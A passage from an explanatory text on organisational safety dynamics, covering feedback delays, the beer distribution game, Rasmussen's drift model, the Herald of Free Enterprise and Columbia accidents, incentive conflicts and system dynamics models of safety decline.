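A regulator may do nothing for years and then introduce a large package of rules after a disaster. Companies behave similarly when they ignore a small backlog and start a campaign once it becomes embarrassing. The formula eτr applies to small, regular corrections in proportion to the latest gap, so its result for Rasmussen's delay of 6–10 years, a standing gap equal to 16–27 years of drift, means little here.

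The delay also varies. A company may hire inspectors faster in an emergency, while an overloaded department may report more slowly when the backlog is growing. Budgets limit how strongly managers can respond, and a backlog can't fall below zero, so real swings do not grow forever, as they can in the equation. People can also anticipate a problem without waiting for a report.

The equation's most serious omission for safety is irreversible harm. It lets head office correct any large gap later, but in a plant a relief valve may fail during the months when its inspection is overdue. Two companies with the same average backlog can therefore face different risks if the backlog swings widely at one of them.

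Flach and colleagues advise against using analytic control models to represent whole organisations. They expect an accurate model to be so complex that its behaviour would be as surprising as the organisation's, and they warn against simplifying a problem until it fits a solvable equation. Simulations can relax some of the assumptions, but modellers then have to estimate more quantities. The limits of 0.26 and 0.061 are therefore no guide to an actual maintenance budget. The equation is more useful for comparing changes to the same loop, because its main result, that a longer delay leaves less room for a strong response, does not depend on exact numbers.

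### The beer distribution game

Sterman (1987) examines whether people allow for delay, using a board game about the production and distribution of beer. The working paper, *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, was published as a journal article in 1989. Each team has a retailer who sells to customers, a wholesaler who supplies the retailer, a distributor who supplies the wholesaler, and a factory that supplies the distributor. Orders and shipments take time, so beer arrives at least three weeks after a player orders it, and later if the supplier has run out.

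Every player starts with 12 cases in stock. Each week, they pay $0.50 for each case in stock and $1.00 for each case they owe a customer. The team tries to minimise its total cost, but its members may not discuss their decisions. Customers buy four cases a week until week 5, then eight a week from then on. Only the retailer sees these purchases. Sterman told players that the game would last 50 weeks but stopped it after about 36, so that they would not change their behaviour as the end approached.

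He collected records from 48 games (192 players) and kept the 11 games (44 players) whose records were accurate enough. The average team's costs were ten times those of a computer simulation that used a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings and had no more information than the players. The discarded games tended to have slightly higher costs and wider swings, so players overall probably did somewhat worse.

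Although customers never bought more than eight cases a week, factory orders peaked at an average of 32. Stocks ran out, and unfilled orders generally peaked between weeks 20 and 25. Then the beer arrived, and stocks peaked between weeks 25 and 30. The cycle lasted 21 weeks on average.

Sterman fitted each player's decisions to a rule:

orders = expected demand + α(S′ − S − β·SL)

S is the player's stock, less any unfilled orders, and SL is the beer they have ordered but not yet received. S′ is the target for the two combined, α is the gain, and β is the share of the beer on order that the player takes into account. β averaged 0.34, and only five of the 44 players had a β above two-thirds. Sterman compares ignoring the beer on order to ordering another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived. On average, the rule explained 71% of the variation in players' orders.

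One factory player had a gain of 0.65 per week and ignored the beer on order entirely. With a three-week delay, kτ was about 1.95, above the stability limit of 1.57, although the comparison is rough because the game proceeds in weekly steps. This player's orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and stock later reached 69 cases. Another factory player, who counted all the beer on order and used a gain of 0.35, reduced the swings, with orders that varied less than the distributor's. In Sterman's simulations, counting everything on order and correcting the whole gap each week gave the lowest costs, which agrees with the result for corrections under way.

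Most players never realised they had caused the swings. When Sterman asked them after the game to draw customer demand, most drew a rise to between 12 and 40 cases followed by a collapse, and many thought better demand forecasts would have helped. A manager who makes the same mistake will look for an outside cause of every swing and leave the policy that produces it unchanged.

### Other experiments with delayed feedback

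Uncertainty about customer demand does not fully explain these results. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, ran a similar game in which every player knew the distribution of demand. They also removed the usual operational causes of the bullwhip effect, but orders still became more variable further up the chain.

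The evidence on the length of the delay is less consistent. *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989) asked people to control a stock on a computer. Their actions changed the stock directly and also influenced the disturbance acting on it. Diehl varied the strength and delay of that second effect. People did worse when it was stronger, but he could not show that a longer delay made any difference. These were early results from a continuing study. Researchers now commonly cite a later experiment, *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995), as evidence that delay worsens performance.

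They also cite the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer, whose participants acted as fire chiefs and directed units against simulated forest fires. The fires kept spreading while participants waited for reports, and delayed feedback harmed their performance. This task resembles an industrial emergency more closely than the beer game does, because the hazard grows by itself while people wait for certainty.

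### Whether professionals would do better

Sterman's players were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, executives attending short courses and senior executives of a computer company. He does not report results for each group separately, so the experiment does not show whether the executives did better than the students. The setting was also artificial. Players bet only $1 each, had little time for each decision and could not telephone their suppliers.

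An earlier experiment by Sterman reduces some of these doubts. People playing alone made investment decisions for a simulated economy, with perfect information and no time limit. They also failed to allow for actions that had not yet taken effect, and a similar rule explained 85% of the variation in their decisions. In another study, managers of an insurance company played a game about handling claims and appeared to make the same kind of mistake. Handling claims is closer to safety management than selling beer is, but the study was still in progress when Sterman wrote.

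Sterman thinks the problem arises when many companies invest at the same time without knowing one another's plans, not because real managers forget what they have ordered. Something similar could happen after an accident. If a regulator, an insurer and head office each demanded a correction large enough to solve the whole problem, the plant could receive three times the correction it needed, even if each of them remembered what it had asked for.

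Practice also helps. In two experiments with the beer game, Fu and Gonzalez, at Carnegie Mellon University, found that players improved significantly when they played repeatedly. This is encouraging for control room operators, who can practise on a simulator and see the results within minutes. Senior managers have fewer opportunities to learn this way. A beer game takes about 90 minutes, but a full swing in the inspection example takes about two years, so an executive who stays for four years sees only two.

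## How conflicting goals move work toward the safety limit

In the inspection example, head office had a single aim, a backlog of 200. Real companies also want to save money and deliver on time, and Wahlström and Rollenhagen conclude that preferences in a control loop cannot depend on safety alone. A preference relation has to rank every outcome, including a cheaper day with a slightly higher risk. If many controllers each accept a slightly higher risk, the work can approach the limit of safe operation even though none of them chose that.

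### The migration model

Rasmussen describes everyday work as moving within a space that has three limits. Past the first, the company fails financially; past the second, the workload is unacceptable to the staff; and past the third, the work is unsafe. Within these limits, people keep varying their methods as conditions change from day to day. He compares these variations to Brownian motion, the random movement of molecules in a gas.

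The jitter has a direction because managers reward cheaper ways of working and staff find ways that take less effort. Both pressures push work away from the financial and workload limits, and therefore toward the safety limit. *Going Solid*, a 2005 paper on patient safety that Rasmussen wrote with the physician Richard Cook, adds that the position of the work is always changing, and that an organisation is stable when the movements are small.

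The risk grows much faster than the change in working practice. Suppose daily variation follows a normal curve, each day is independent, and the plant operates 250 days a year.

| Distance from normal work to the limit | Chance of crossing it on a given day | How often that happens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 1 in 31,600 | Once in 126 years |
| 3 standard deviations | 1 in 741 | Once in 3 years |
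| 2 standard deviations | 1 in 44 | Nearly 6 times a year |

A plant that moves from four to three standard deviations from the safety limit becomes over 40 times more dangerous. It still has a 71% chance of not crossing the limit in the next year, so its managers will see the savings before they see the danger.

Safety campaigns push work away from the safety limit, but Rasmussen argues that they are effective only while they last. If cost pressure would use up a plant's safety margin in 12 months, a six-month campaign that exactly offsets the pressure's effect only delays this to month 18, because the pressure itself remains.

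### Why people may use up a wider margin

Rasmussen warns that if normal work is moved further from the limit to make it safer, people will very likely adapt. He cites studies of anti-lock brakes and separate bicycle paths in which changes in behaviour offset the safety improvement. For example, if better brakes shorten a car's stopping distance from 40 metres to 32, a driver who then follows the car in front 8 metres more closely has the same margin as before. The driver may even be worse off if the new design makes loss of control more abrupt or leaves less room to recover.

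The psychologist Gerald Wilde explained such findings by "risk homeostasis", the idea that people adjust their behaviour to keep perceived risk constant. Rasmussen thinks people respond to how the car or machine handles, without tracking the risk itself. His explanation suggests that a safety measure can last if people can neither feel the extra safety margin nor gain anything by using it. The cold-water dispenser gave restaurant staff no extra margin they could use to work faster. By contrast, the owner of a ferry with extra stability may be tempted to carry more lorries.

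Rasmussen would rather make the limit visible and let people practise near it than demand a large margin that erodes unpredictably under pressure. He argues that working close to a known limit may be safer.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. Water flooded the vehicle deck, and the ship capsized just outside the harbour, 23 minutes after leaving its berth. The UK government's page on the accident, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the death toll as 193, five more than the official inquiry had confirmed in its report that September.

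The inquiry, led by the judge Barry Sheen, found that the assistant bosun, who was supposed to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The bosun was the last man on the vehicle deck but did not consider closing the doors his job. The chief officer, who had to make sure the doors were secure, left after seeing a man he took for the assistant bosun. The master, on the bridge, had no instrument to show whether the doors were open.

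Several earlier decisions had made the ship vulnerable to this lapse.

| Decision | Reason for it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Design: a vehicle deck without dividing walls | Lorries could drive straight through | Water could run to one side and overturn the ship |
| Loading: ballast water in the bow tanks | At high spring tides, Zeebrugge's ramp could not reach the upper vehicle deck | The ship sailed about 0.8 metres deeper at the bow than at the stern |
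| Crewing: two deck officers under the master, where the Calais route had three | A longer crossing gave officers more time to rest | Fewer people shared the work of loading and departure |
| Scheduling: pressure to leave 15 minutes early | A slow turnaround delays later crossings | Officers felt they had to leave the berth as soon as loading ended |
| Reporting: the master assumed the ship was ready unless someone reported a problem | Fewer routine reports | Silence could mean closed doors or an absent man |

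The company's orders also gave the loading officer two jobs in different places if he was officer of the watch. He had to see that the doors were secure, but he also had to be on the bridge about 15 minutes before sailing. Closing the doors took less than three minutes. The senior master of another of the company's ferries had pointed out the conflict between these duties in 1982.

Company ships had already sailed with bow or stern doors open at least five times. Other conditions, such as speed and trim, presumably kept the water out each time. After one such departure, the master of a sister ship asked in 1985 for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed. One manager asked in reply whether they needed an indicator to show that the storekeeper was "awake and sober". The company also considered £25,000 too much for a pump that would have emptied the ballast tanks faster.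 Within days of the disaster, it fitted indicator lights to the Herald's sister ships.

Rasmussen argues that no decision-maker could see the whole danger. That is fair to the person who planned the crewing, who had no reason to think about ballast. But several masters saw parts of the danger and reported them to managers who could have acted. The inquiry was harsher than Rasmussen, blaming the company's managers as well as the crew and writing of a "disease of sloppiness".

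The lights also count against Rasmussen's claim that if one trigger is prevented, another will cause the accident. The inquiry thought the disaster might well not have happened if the company had seriously considered the request for them in 1985. Lights would have worked whether a man was asleep, delayed or struggling with a jammed door. They are also a good example of Rasmussen's own advice to make the safety limit visible.

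### How goals conflict

Managers, owners and regulators can disagree about a safety measure for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Suppose a repair costs £100,000 and lasts ten years. Without it, there is a 2% chance each year of an accident that would cost the company £4 million and people outside the company another £4 million.

People in the same organisation can have different goals. A manager paid only for output has no financial reason to consider the risk of an accident, and postpones repairs. The company could make that manager responsible for the condition of the equipment as well. In the Herald of Free Enterprise case, the port's operations manager pressed for early departures, while the master was responsible for making sure the ship was fit for sea.

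A company and a regulator may both want safe and affordable production but give different weight to losses that fall on others. Over one year, the company's own expected loss is £80,000, which is less than the repair costs. A regulator who counts everyone's losses arrives at £160,000 and would order the repair. Liability law or insurance can narrow this gap by making the company pay for the harm it causes to others.

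Over ten years, the company's own expected loss is £800,000, eight times the cost of the repair. A manager who expects to leave in a year may accept these figures and still postpone the repair, because most of that loss would fall after they leave. Telling this manager that safety matters will achieve little. An inspection at handover, or a bonus that the company pays several years later, would give the manager a personal reason to make the repair now.

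Rasmussen writes that markets, careers, financial forecasts and protection against major accidents have different time horizons. Wahlström and Rollenhagen add that preferences may differ between the design, construction, operation and closure of a plant.

Even when every level of a control structure is in place, the same market can push several of them in the same direction, so the upper levels do not necessarily have steadier goals than the lower ones. Rasmussen uses evidence from supertanker and ferry accidents to map the conflicts in shipping during the depressed market of the 1980s. Competition neutralised the insurers and national administrations that might have restrained shipowners. An insurer that insisted on expensive safeguards could presumably lose the customer to a rival. Owners influenced the classification societies, which certify that ships are sound, and neither the owners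 nor the societies kept legislators adequately informed.

### How a bonus for one task can weaken another

Goals can also conflict within one person's job. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs in which an employer wants several tasks done but can measure some better than others (*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, 1991).

Consider a supervisor who spends a hours a day on production and m hours on maintenance. The employer can measure production but not the quality of maintenance. The supervisor takes satisfaction worth 6 from each hour of either task, and receives a bonus b for each hour's worth of production. Effort becomes more tiring as the hours increase, and time spent on one task makes the other more tiring too. The supervisor chooses a and m to maximise

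6(a + m) + b·a − ½(a² + m² + a·m)

At the maximum, another hour of either task would bring as much fatigue as reward:

a + m/2 = 6 + b  and  m + a/2 = 6

| Bonus | Production | Maintenance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| 3 | 8 hours | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| 6 | 12 hours | 0 hours | 12 hours |

By the last row, the bonus has made the supervisor too tired to do maintenance. The supervisor still values maintenance as much as in the first row, and nobody has given an order to neglect it.

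Each extra unit of bonus adds 4/3 of an hour of production and removes 2/3 of an hour of maintenance. If an hour of production is worth p to the employer and an hour of maintenance is worth q, the best bonus is p − q/2. The employer should therefore pay no production bonus if an hour of maintenance is worth at least twice as much as an hour of production. When output also depends on luck and the supervisor dislikes risk, any worthwhile bonus should be smaller.

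A bonus of 3 for each task would raise both to six hours, but the employer would have to measure the maintenance actually done. Checklists may not show this, since staff at Texas City had ticked off steps they never carried out. Holmström and Milgrom also consider giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one employee and the rest to another. The person responsible for maintenance then has no production bonus to work toward.

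The result depends on the two tasks competing for effort. If maintenance made production easier, the term a·m would have the opposite sign, and a production bonus would increase maintenance. Maintenance on the same machine can do both, because it takes time away from production this week and prevents breakdowns next year. The length of the bonus period may therefore matter as much as the size of the bonus.

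### What the evidence says about financial pressure

Stock market analysts forecast companies' earnings, and a company's share price may fall sharply if its earnings miss a forecast even slightly. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether this pressure affects injuries. They used 35,350 annual workplace records from 868 firms, excluding financial firms and regulated industries, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), which reproduces the researchers' own article.

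Injury and illness rates were 5–15% higher when a firm met or just beat its forecast, after allowing for other factors. OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* gives the absolute rates as about one worker in 24 at these firms and one in 27 at the comparison firms, a difference of about five injuries a year in a workforce of 1,000.

Firms that missed their forecasts and firms that beat them comfortably both had lower injury rates than firms that met or narrowly beat them. This pattern makes some other explanations less likely. For example, if injuries rose simply because strong demand kept everyone busy, firms that comfortably beat their forecasts should have had many injuries too. The extra injuries went along with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which may include training and oversight. The researchers' summary,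 *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), reports a weaker relation in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and among firms with many government contracts.

These associations may not be causal. Managers willing to manipulate their accounts to meet a forecast may also be careless about safety, in which case abolishing forecasts would not make their workplaces much safer. The data come from injury reports, so if firms under pressure hide more of their injuries than other firms do, the true gap is larger.

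In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found that injury rates rose after negative shocks to a company's cash flow and fell after positive ones. A shock from outside the company is unlikely to result from its safety management, so this is better evidence that money itself affects injuries.

Studies of airlines are less consistent. Devra Golbe (1986) found no significant relation between profits and safety. Nancy Rose (1990) studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that more profitable airlines went on to have fewer accidents and incidents, particularly among the smaller carriers. Because she compared accidents with earlier profits, the accidents could not have caused the low profits, but deteriorating management could have caused both. Peter Madsen (2013) found that US airlines were most likely to have accidents and incidents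 when their profits were close to their targets.

Madsen's result resembles Caskey and Ozel's, and neither quite fits the migration model. If the pressure came from the threat of financial failure, the firms that missed their targets should have been the least safe. A target that managers can just reach seems to act as an additional limit, which Rasmussen's diagram would need to include. Managers may work harder to stay above this limit than to avoid bankruptcy, which is more distant.

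Caskey and Ozel's evidence is also mostly about injuries to individual workers, which are a poor guide to the risk of explosions. The airline studies are closer to the rare accidents that concern Rasmussen, but their data include few serious accidents.

### Testing the drift account

The migration model explains drift, but critics object that investigators read drift into events once they know an accident followed. Almost every company has postponed repairs and cut staff. When a plant explodes, these decisions look like steps toward the explosion, but nobody investigates a plant that made the same decisions and did not explode. AcciMap, the method that accompanies the model, makes this problem worse because it starts from an accident.

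The account can also become impossible to refute, because an analyst can attribute movement toward the limit to cost pressure and movement away from it to counter-pressure. For example, US airlines faced much stronger competition after deregulation in 1978, yet their fatal accident rate continued to fall. A defender can reasonably reply that better aircraft and government inspection outweighed the cost pressure, but then the theory can't predict anything until someone has measured both pressures.

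A claim of drift also needs evidence that things were once better. For the Herald, that evidence is only partial. The company reduced the number of officers when it moved the ship to Zeebrugge, and in August 1986 a manager there demanded earlier departures, so the Herald's safety margin probably did shrink. But the loading officer's duties already conflicted by 1982, and a ship had left port with its doors open in 1983. These look more like long-standing faults than recent drift.

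Texas City provides better evidence because its staff recorded the rise in leaks and overdue safety tasks before the explosion. But investigators chose to examine that refinery because of the explosion.

A study of hand washing in hospitals avoids this problem. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (2017), Bradley Staats and colleagues used electronic sensors in 71 hospital units to record whether staff cleaned their hands when they should. Compliance rose after monitoring began, then gradually declined during the three and a half years of the study. In units that stopped monitoring, it fell below its original level. Rasmussen would expect compliance to decline when a counter-pressure weakens or ends, but the fall below the original level is worse than his model predicts, since the end of a campaign should only allow the old drift to resume. However,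 the study measured a safety practice, not how close the units were to an outbreak of infection.

Morrison and Wears (2017), in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, built a mathematical simulation of Rasmussen's model. In it, pressure for better performance shifts what an organisation accepts as safe, until it operates with a very high risk of catastrophe. They report that the simulation faithfully reproduces the behaviour Rasmussen described. This is a useful check, because the steps in a verbal theory may not follow from one another. But because the simulation was built from Rasmussen's assumptions and judged against his description, it cannot show that real organisations behave this way.

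Some related simulations depend on even less data. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Deep Coal Miners’ Unsafe Behavior Based on HFACS-CM-SEM-SD* simulates a mine over 250 months, using 15 experts' scores out of 100 as starting values. *An evolutionary game-theoretic analysis of construction workers' unsafe behavior* describes its data values as "not necessarily real" but defends the trends. These simulations can suggest which pressures to measure, but they can't replace the measurements.

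*Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) describes two difficulties in measuring drift in software. First, many useful signals are shares of a total, and ordinary methods of detecting unusual changes can confuse a harmless trade-off with growing risk. Suppose a team spends 50% of its effort on new features, 40% on support and 10% on testing. Moving five percentage points to features from either support or testing is a change of the same size by the usual measure of distance, but the first reduces support by an eighth and the second halves testing. Second, software changes so quickly that a fixed set of measurements may be out of date before the rare failure it was meant to predict. The paper outlines a way to handle both problems but does not present a tested instrument.

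Relief valves would be an easier place to start, because their number and purpose change slowly. Researchers could choose an indicator, such as the share of valves tested on time, and agree on an unacceptable value before collecting data. They could then follow many plants under different degrees of financial pressure, including plants that never have an accident. If plants under heavy pressure moved away from that limit as often as toward it, the migration model would be wrong about such plants.

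## How delay and production pressure reinforce each other

A plant that cancels an inspection saves money the same week, but any harm may not appear for years. Until then, managers see lower costs and no accidents, which is also what they would see if the inspection had been unnecessary. Marais (2005), in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, attributes much of the apparent conflict between safety and performance to the fact that organisations measure performance over the short term but observe safety only indirectly and over the long term. She argues that the conflict weakens when managers consider a longer period.

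Delay and production pressure also do more damage together than separately. Neglected equipment eventually breaks down and puts the plant behind schedule, which leaves less time for inspections and gives the plant a reason to cut maintenance further.

### Stocks and feedback loops

System dynamics, a method the engineer Jay Forrester developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1950s, can simulate such processes. A model consists of stocks, the flows that change them, and feedback loops. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the water in a tank, a backlog of repairs or the skill of a workforce. It changes only through its inflows and outflows, so it responds late to a decision. A company that stops training its staff today will have almost the same skills tomorrow.

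A balancing loop counteracts change. The device that controls the water tank creates one, and so does a head office that pays for more inspections when the backlog rises. A reinforcing loop amplifies change. When breakdowns increase, mechanics have less time for planned maintenance, which leads to more breakdowns. The loop also works in the other direction, since fewer breakdowns leave more time for maintenance that prevents others.

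In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, Leveson (2004) added system dynamics to her hazard analysis because control structure diagrams are static. Such a diagram can show that a safety department reports to the production manager, but not how five years of budget cuts will affect the department.

### The capability trap

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, used system dynamics to explain why most process improvement programmes achieve little. They drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals and semiconductors. The central stock in their model is capability, which in a factory means the usable output from each hour of work. Maintenance, training and improvement add to it, and wear and obsolescence reduce it.

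Managers who miss a production target can ask people to work harder or give them time to improve the process. Working harder brings results immediately, but people soon run out of spare hours. They then take time from maintenance and training, which raises output at first because capability declines only slowly. Eventually the lost capability causes output to fall short of the target, and managers press for still more production. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

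Suppose a team has 100 hours a week. It spends 80 running a production line and 20 on maintenance, which is exactly the amount that falls due each week. The line makes 10 units an hour, and each overdue hour of maintenance lowers that rate by 0.01 units. Managers want more than the usual 800 units a week, so they move 10 hours from maintenance to production. When output drops below 800, they move the remaining 10.

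| Week | Hours running the line | Overdue maintenance (hours) | Units per hour | Weekly output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first cut | 80 | 0 | 10 | 800 |
| 0, after the first cut | 90 | 0 | 10 | 900 |
| 12, before the second cut | 90 | 120 | 8.8 | 792 |
| 12, after the second cut | 100 | 120 | 8.8 | 880 |
| 16 | 100 | 200 | 8 | 800 |
| 26 | 100 | 400 | 6 | 600 |

The first cut keeps output above its old level for 11 weeks and the second for only four, after which the team has no maintenance hours left to cut. Total production since the first cut still stays ahead of the old schedule until about week 24. A manager promoted after five months leaves with a good record, and the successor inherits more than 300 hours of overdue work.

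Going back to the original 20 hours of maintenance in week 26 only stops the backlog growing, and output stays at 480 units a week. If the team instead spends 40 hours on maintenance, output first falls to 360, and the backlog takes 20 weeks to clear. Managers who expect quick results will probably decide within a month that the extra maintenance has failed.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches Repenning and Sterman's simulations of a hypothetical process, in which working harder raises performance at first but lowers it later, while improvement work has the opposite effect. The neglected line produces less, so managers eventually notice that something is wrong. Neglecting safety equipment is more dangerous in this respect, because a relief valve may give no such warning.

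### Why managers draw the wrong lesson

Managers can also misread the early gains. Repenning and Sterman describe a manager who thinks the staff are lazy and demands the equivalent of six more productive hours a week from each person. Staff find two hours by shortening breaks and take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees all six and concludes that each person had been idle for six hours a week, three times the true slack. The mistake is harder to detect if staff hide their shortcuts. When capability later declines, the manager blames the staff again.

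Promotion can strengthen the trap. The paper's title quotes an engineer at a car company, where people earned credit for rescuing projects in trouble but not for preventing the trouble. If the rescuers become senior managers, they may choose successors who work the same way.

The best evidence that companies can escape this cycle comes from the chemical company Du Pont. In 1991 it found that it was spending 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry leaders, relative to the value of its plants, while its equipment was available 10–15% less of the time. A team built a system dynamics model and turned it into a game in which employees ran a simulated plant. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not. Pump reliability also improved faster at the plants in the programme.

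BP's refinery at Lima, Ohio, adopted the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, as the game had led managers to expect. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. Safety incidents and lost hours fell to a quarter of their earlier level.

The Du Pont comparison is better than most evidence about management programmes, but Repenning and Sterman do not report that plants were assigned to the programme at random. Plants with more capable managers may have joined first. BP announced in 1996 that it would close the Lima refinery, so the employees who stayed had an unusually strong reason to improve it. Both cases are stronger evidence for planned maintenance than for the model, because a good maintenance programme might have worked without the game.

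### Recurring patterns of decline

*Archetypes for organizational safety*, by Marais, Saleh and Leveson, describes a set of feedback patterns that recur in accidents. The four patterns below, with their cases and remedies, come from a shorter paper by Marais and Leveson, *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*.

Accidents lead to closer oversight, which reduces accidents. People then become complacent, see the oversight as an unnecessary expense and cut it. Risk rises, but accidents do not follow immediately, so the lower level of oversight seems sufficient. This is a balancing loop with a long delay, and like the inspection backlog, it can oscillate. After a launch pad fire in 1967, NASA built one of the best safety programmes of its time. Once the shuttle had completed its test flights, the agency declared it operational and reduced or reorganised several of its safety groups. The commission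 on the Challenger accident later described a "silent safety program". Marais and Leveson propose setting the level of oversight by the long-term trend in risk instead of the number of recent accidents. This is sound advice, but it requires a measure of risk that does not depend on accidents, which many companies lack.

**Eroding goals.** A company that falls short of a safety goal can improve safety or lower the goal, and lowering the goal is quicker. Each reduction makes the next one easier to accept. Managers may not see that they are lowering the goal if they keep it but postpone the deadline, or count a department's reorganisation as progress. NASA presented its reorganisation of safety after Challenger as a major improvement, yet many of the old weaknesses were evident again after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. The remedy is to tie goals to an outside standard that the company's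 managers cannot change.

A remedy can worsen the problem it was meant to fix. Suppose a plant blames breakdowns on careless maintenance. Managers write more detailed procedures and discipline offenders, which may reduce errors for a time. But skilled workers resent the supervision and leave, and others hide their mistakes. Breakdowns increase, and managers tighten the rules again. Marais and Leveson report that when the US aviation regulator gave immunity to pilots who reported near-collisions, the number of reports tripled. When it withdrew the immunity, reports fell to a sixth. This is good evidence that punishment discourages reporting, but it doesn't show that the other steps in the cycle occur. Marais and Leveson recommend diagnosing the underlying problem before choosing a solution.

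A quick repair that treats only the symptom removes the visible problem and, with it, the pressure to find the cause. Investigators at nuclear plants, for example, tended to settle on a few immediate causes whose remedies were easy and acceptable to powerful people. Marais and Leveson recommend looking for root causes and getting everyone involved to commit to removing them, though investigators would still have to decide where to stop looking.

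Investigators and managers can usefully ask whether these patterns are present. But an analyst could probably find at least one of them in any large organisation, so as a theory they have the same weakness as the drift account.

### The loss of Columbia

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and struck the left wing. On 1 February, as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, hot gas entered the wing through the damaged area. The vehicle broke up and all seven astronauts died.

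NASA's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report of August 2003, foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable images. Each safe return made managers more confident that foam was a maintenance problem and not a danger to the crew. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit one of the booster rockets. Managers asked for an analysis but did not require a solution before the next flight, and they postponed its due date until after Columbia's launch.

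The programme was also under financial and schedule pressure. The board reported that the programme's budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power over a decade. NASA had promised to launch an important section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and employees received a screensaver that counted down to the deadline. Treating foam as a serious hazard would have meant grounding the shuttles. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to obtain images of the wing, but managers did not pursue them.

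The board concluded that NASA's organisational culture had contributed as much to the accident as the foam had. Its account fits the combined mechanism well, since safe landings gave NASA early feedback that it was right to keep flying, and the schedule gave it a reason to welcome that feedback. But foam had been coming off since the shuttle's early flights, and the same part of the tank had shed foam in 1983, long before the budget cuts of the 1990s. Pressure therefore helps explain why NASA did not correct its mistake, but explains less well how the mistake began.

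### Simulations of NASA's safety organisation

After the accident, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, built a simple model of the shuttle programme. In one loop, meeting the launch schedule raises expectations, which increases the pressure to launch more often. In another, solving safety problems makes people complacent, so they spend less on safety. In the simulation, risk rose unnoticed and fell in long cycles. They concluded that NASA should examine safety most carefully when the programme appears most successful.

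They then built a more detailed model with nine connected parts, including the launch rate, the ageing of the shuttles, the safety budget, staff skills and learning from incidents. Another part was the new Independent Technical Authority, which NASA had set up to improve technical decisions that affected safety. It was included because NASA wanted to know how to monitor it.

The researchers ran the model 200 times, each time randomly changing the settings that described the authority by up to 30% in either direction. In more than 75% of the runs, the authority quickly became effective and kept risk low for a long time, although complacency slowly weakened it. In the other runs, it improved at first but then collapsed, and accidents became frequent.

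In the runs where the authority collapsed, it had several weaknesses at once, such as too few staff, too little money and too little support. As it lost influence, risk grew and its staff had more problems to deal with. Accidents eventually brought more money for safety analysis, but by then the authority had lost so much credibility that it could do little with the results. Overwhelmed staff issued many waivers, which allowed flights to go ahead without meeting all the requirements.

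In the simulations, the number of waivers became significant only when risk was already rising rapidly. The number of incidents under investigation gave an earlier warning. Dulac and colleagues also suggested watching whether the authority could still attract the best engineers, because people inside an organisation know which jobs carry influence.

The 75% figure depends on the starting values and on the choice of 30%, and a wider range could have given a different proportion, so it is not the probability that the real authority would succeed. The time scale is also unrealistic. In one of the successful runs, a serious incident or accident occurs around month 850, about 71 years after the start, whereas the shuttles flew for 30 years.

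The same research group later simulated NASA's plans to return to the Moon. In the simulation, attempts to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because hurried work had to be redone, and made the design much less safe. Early attention to safety improved both the schedule and the budget. If this result holds for real projects, some schedule pressure adds danger while saving almost no time.

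### How interruptions accumulate

In the NASA model, investigators with too many cases cut corners, their corrections became less effective, and more incidents followed. Jenny Rudolph and Nelson Repenning studied a similar overload in *Disaster Dynamics* (2002), using the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife as a main example. A bomb at another airport had diverted both aircraft to Tenerife, where the crews faced a crowded airport, fog, unfamiliar taxiing instructions and, for one of them, a legal limit on working hours. None of these interruptions was disastrous on its own, but 583 people died after one aircraft began take-off without clearance.

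The model's main stock is the number of interruptions that people have not yet dealt with. A moderate number makes them work faster, but too many cause so much stress that they work more slowly. Suppose a crew with n pending interruptions resolves n(1 − n/20) of them an hour. Its fastest rate is five an hour, when 10 are pending. If new ones arrive at a steady rate a, the number pending stops changing when

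n(1 − n/20) = a, so n = 10 ± √(100 − 20a)

The lower solution is stable because a few extra interruptions make the crew work faster and catch up. The higher solution is a tipping point. Above it, each additional interruption slows the crew further, so the backlog grows without limit.

| New interruptions per hour | Pending number settles at | Tipping point | Room for a sudden burst |
|---|---|---|---|
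| 3.2 | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| 4.2 | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| 4.8 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

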